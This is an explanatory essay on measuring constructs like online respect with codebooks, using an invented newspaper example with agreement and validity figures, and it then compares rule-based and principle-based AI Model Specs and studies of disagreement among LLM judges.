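Suppose the newspaper has two codebooks for respect, each with an alpha of 0.85. All the numbers here are invented. Under the courtesy codebook, a comment is respectful if it contains thanks, praise, a greeting or a statement of respect, and no insult. Under the response codebook, a comment is respectful if it answers a specific point someone made and does not ridicule that person. Under the latest rule in the response codebook, coders label any comment that answers nobody "not respectful". Fresh readers find 200 of 400 comments respectful.

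| Check | Courtesy codebook | Response codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with fresh readers | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Comments the latest rule removed from "respectful" | 9, of which readers found 3 respectful | 78, of which readers found 70 respectful |
| Coded respectful: messages welcoming newcomers / comments that moderators deleted | 88% / 10% | 14% / 8% |
| Kappa between a list of 30 phrases and a coder | 0.82 | 0.20 |
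| Readers prefer a version rewritten for a higher score | 41 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| New coders with only the written codebook: two coders / one coder twice | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.88 |

The newspaper shouldn't use the courtesy codebook to decide which comments to promote, even though it does better on four of the six checks. Its coders do little more than look for 30 phrases, and when writers aimed for a higher score, readers didn't like the results any better. The 95% confidence interval for the 41% runs from about 32% to 51%. It would still be reasonable to use the codebook to describe how courteously past comments were worded.

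The response codebook performs worse but is easier to repair. It identifies only 100 of the 200 respectful comments, and one rule caused 70 of the 100 misses. Without that rule, the correlation with the readers would be 0.76. The rule also explains why so few of the welcoming messages count as respectful.

The codebook's other problem is that new coders agree at only 0.50, even though each is fairly consistent over time. The original team must have learned things that aren't in the codebook. The researcher could add them to the codebook, after checking that they concern respect, or have several new coders label each comment.

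### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on validity as well as agreement:

| | Labels fit the outside evidence | Labels don't fit it |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Keep the codebook, and check again if people start writing for the score | Restore what the rules left out, or give the measure a narrower name |
| **Low agreement** | Keep the definition and average several coders | Find the cause of the disagreement, then revise the definition before adding rules |

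Researchers should use a chance-corrected coefficient to choose the row. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges had high raw agreement mostly because they gave nearly everything the same label, such as "safe". Low agreement with a good fit usually appears only when the researcher averages several coders' labels, because one coder's random errors weaken the fit.

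Adding coders helps only with random error, and it costs more. Baden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which two people code every text and a larger group codes a small share of them.

Adding a holistic rating to the checklist lets coders record what the items omit. But a coder who has just ticked ten boxes may base the overall rating on them, so it is better to ask for that rating first or get it from someone else. The researcher also has to decide what to do when the rating and the checklist conflict. Averaging them hides the conflict, while sending the affected comments to an editor takes time.

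A researcher can report that six of ten coders called a comment uncivil instead of forcing one label. This preserves valid disagreement, but small groups give a poor estimate of it. If the population is evenly divided over a comment, five coders will be unanimous about 6% of the time. Many uses also require a decision. Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed thought their material was genuinely ambiguous but needed a single label anyway.

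Criteria for what must be absent address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics. For the newspaper, one such criterion might be "doesn't deny anyone a say because of the group they belong to". These criteria are harder to check, because a judge has to read the whole comment and can't stop at the first match. On their own, they also reward saying nothing, since a blank comment infringes nobody's rights. This is one reason "must not infringe" is a poor substitute for "must respect".

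Scoring courtesy, engagement and recognition of others' standing separately would prevent a comment's expressions of thanks from offsetting its exclusion of others, but only if researchers don't add the scores together. They would still have to decide how to treat a comment that scores well on one measure and badly on another, and each measure would need its own evidence of validity.

The easiest repair is to rename the measure. "Comments containing courteous phrases" is a less exciting title than "respect online", but it is accurate. Renaming doesn't help if the newspaper keeps rewarding the phrases, because writers will still respond to the reward.

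### Written principles in place of detailed rules

A more radical repair is to replace many detailed rules with principles and rely on the judge's understanding. OpenAI moved partly in this direction on October 29, 2026, when it reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. People and models can use the document to judge whether a response complies, much as coders use a codebook. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

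OpenAI now organizes the guidance around five values. It treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance but kept stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that firm limits also remain where people need protection.

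OpenAI's new Model Spec still has many rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and contrasts its rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. He also objects that OpenAI removed "love humanity" and "be curious" as though they were matters of style. In measurement terms, he thinks the revision left out part of the construct.

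His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. The same mistake is easy to make in a codebook. Coders who practice on easy examples will agree about them, but they won't learn where the concept's boundary is.

Judges can read the same document differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the complete OpenAI Model Spec of the time and asked whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%.

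In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 found nothing false in it, but Claude thought leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not oversights.

Unanimous verdicts could also hide differences. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defense, some models only refused, while others also suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judge rated all of these responses compliant, although the ones with suggestions were clearly more helpful.

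The agreement score of 0.42 doesn't show that principles are less reliable than rules, because that version of the Spec contained both. The researchers also designed the scenarios to make values conflict, so judges would probably agree more about ordinary requests.

He and colleagues tested principles more directly. Five models judged about 1,000 real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%. Requiring unanimity is a strict standard, since five judges who each depart from the usual reading only 13% of the time would fail to be unanimous in about half of cases. The models generally agreed more when the prompt specified how to interpret a rule, for instance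 narrowly or according to its purpose, though the best instruction varied from rule to rule.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes a middle course of supplementing principles with human decisions about particular cases from varied settings. The newspaper could keep the principle "treat other people as equal participants" and attach its ruling on the comment about immigrants, with the reasons. A judge could then recognize the same exclusion in different words. But it might instead learn only that comments about immigrants are suspect, so the cases should include blunt comments about immigration policy that the newspaper found acceptable.

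### The case for rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published seven months before the reorganization, gives a good defense of explicit rules. It argues that "be honest", though a good value, doesn't settle what to do when honesty conflicts with warmth. If the only instruction is "be helpful and safe", the model has to interpret it, and people have nothing specific to debate. Greater intelligence doesn't solve this, because it can't determine which trade-offs between values are right. OpenAI adds that not everything important about a model's behavior can be reduced to rules.

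Rules make decisions easier to predict. A commenter who knows that the newspaper deletes threats can avoid making one, whereas a commenter told to "be respectful" has to guess what the moderator will think. Published rules also make changes in policy clear. If the newspaper relies on a principle instead, switching to a different model judge can change the policy without anyone editing a word.

Rules also leave less room for a judge's own preferences. The forensic experts' scores, for example, were less biased on the scale based mostly on recorded facts. Whoever writes the rules has preferences too, but other people can read the rules and object. If the newspaper publishes the rule "a comment without insults is civil", an immigrant parent can point to the comment that the rule lets through. A judge who applies the same rule without writing it down is much harder to challenge.
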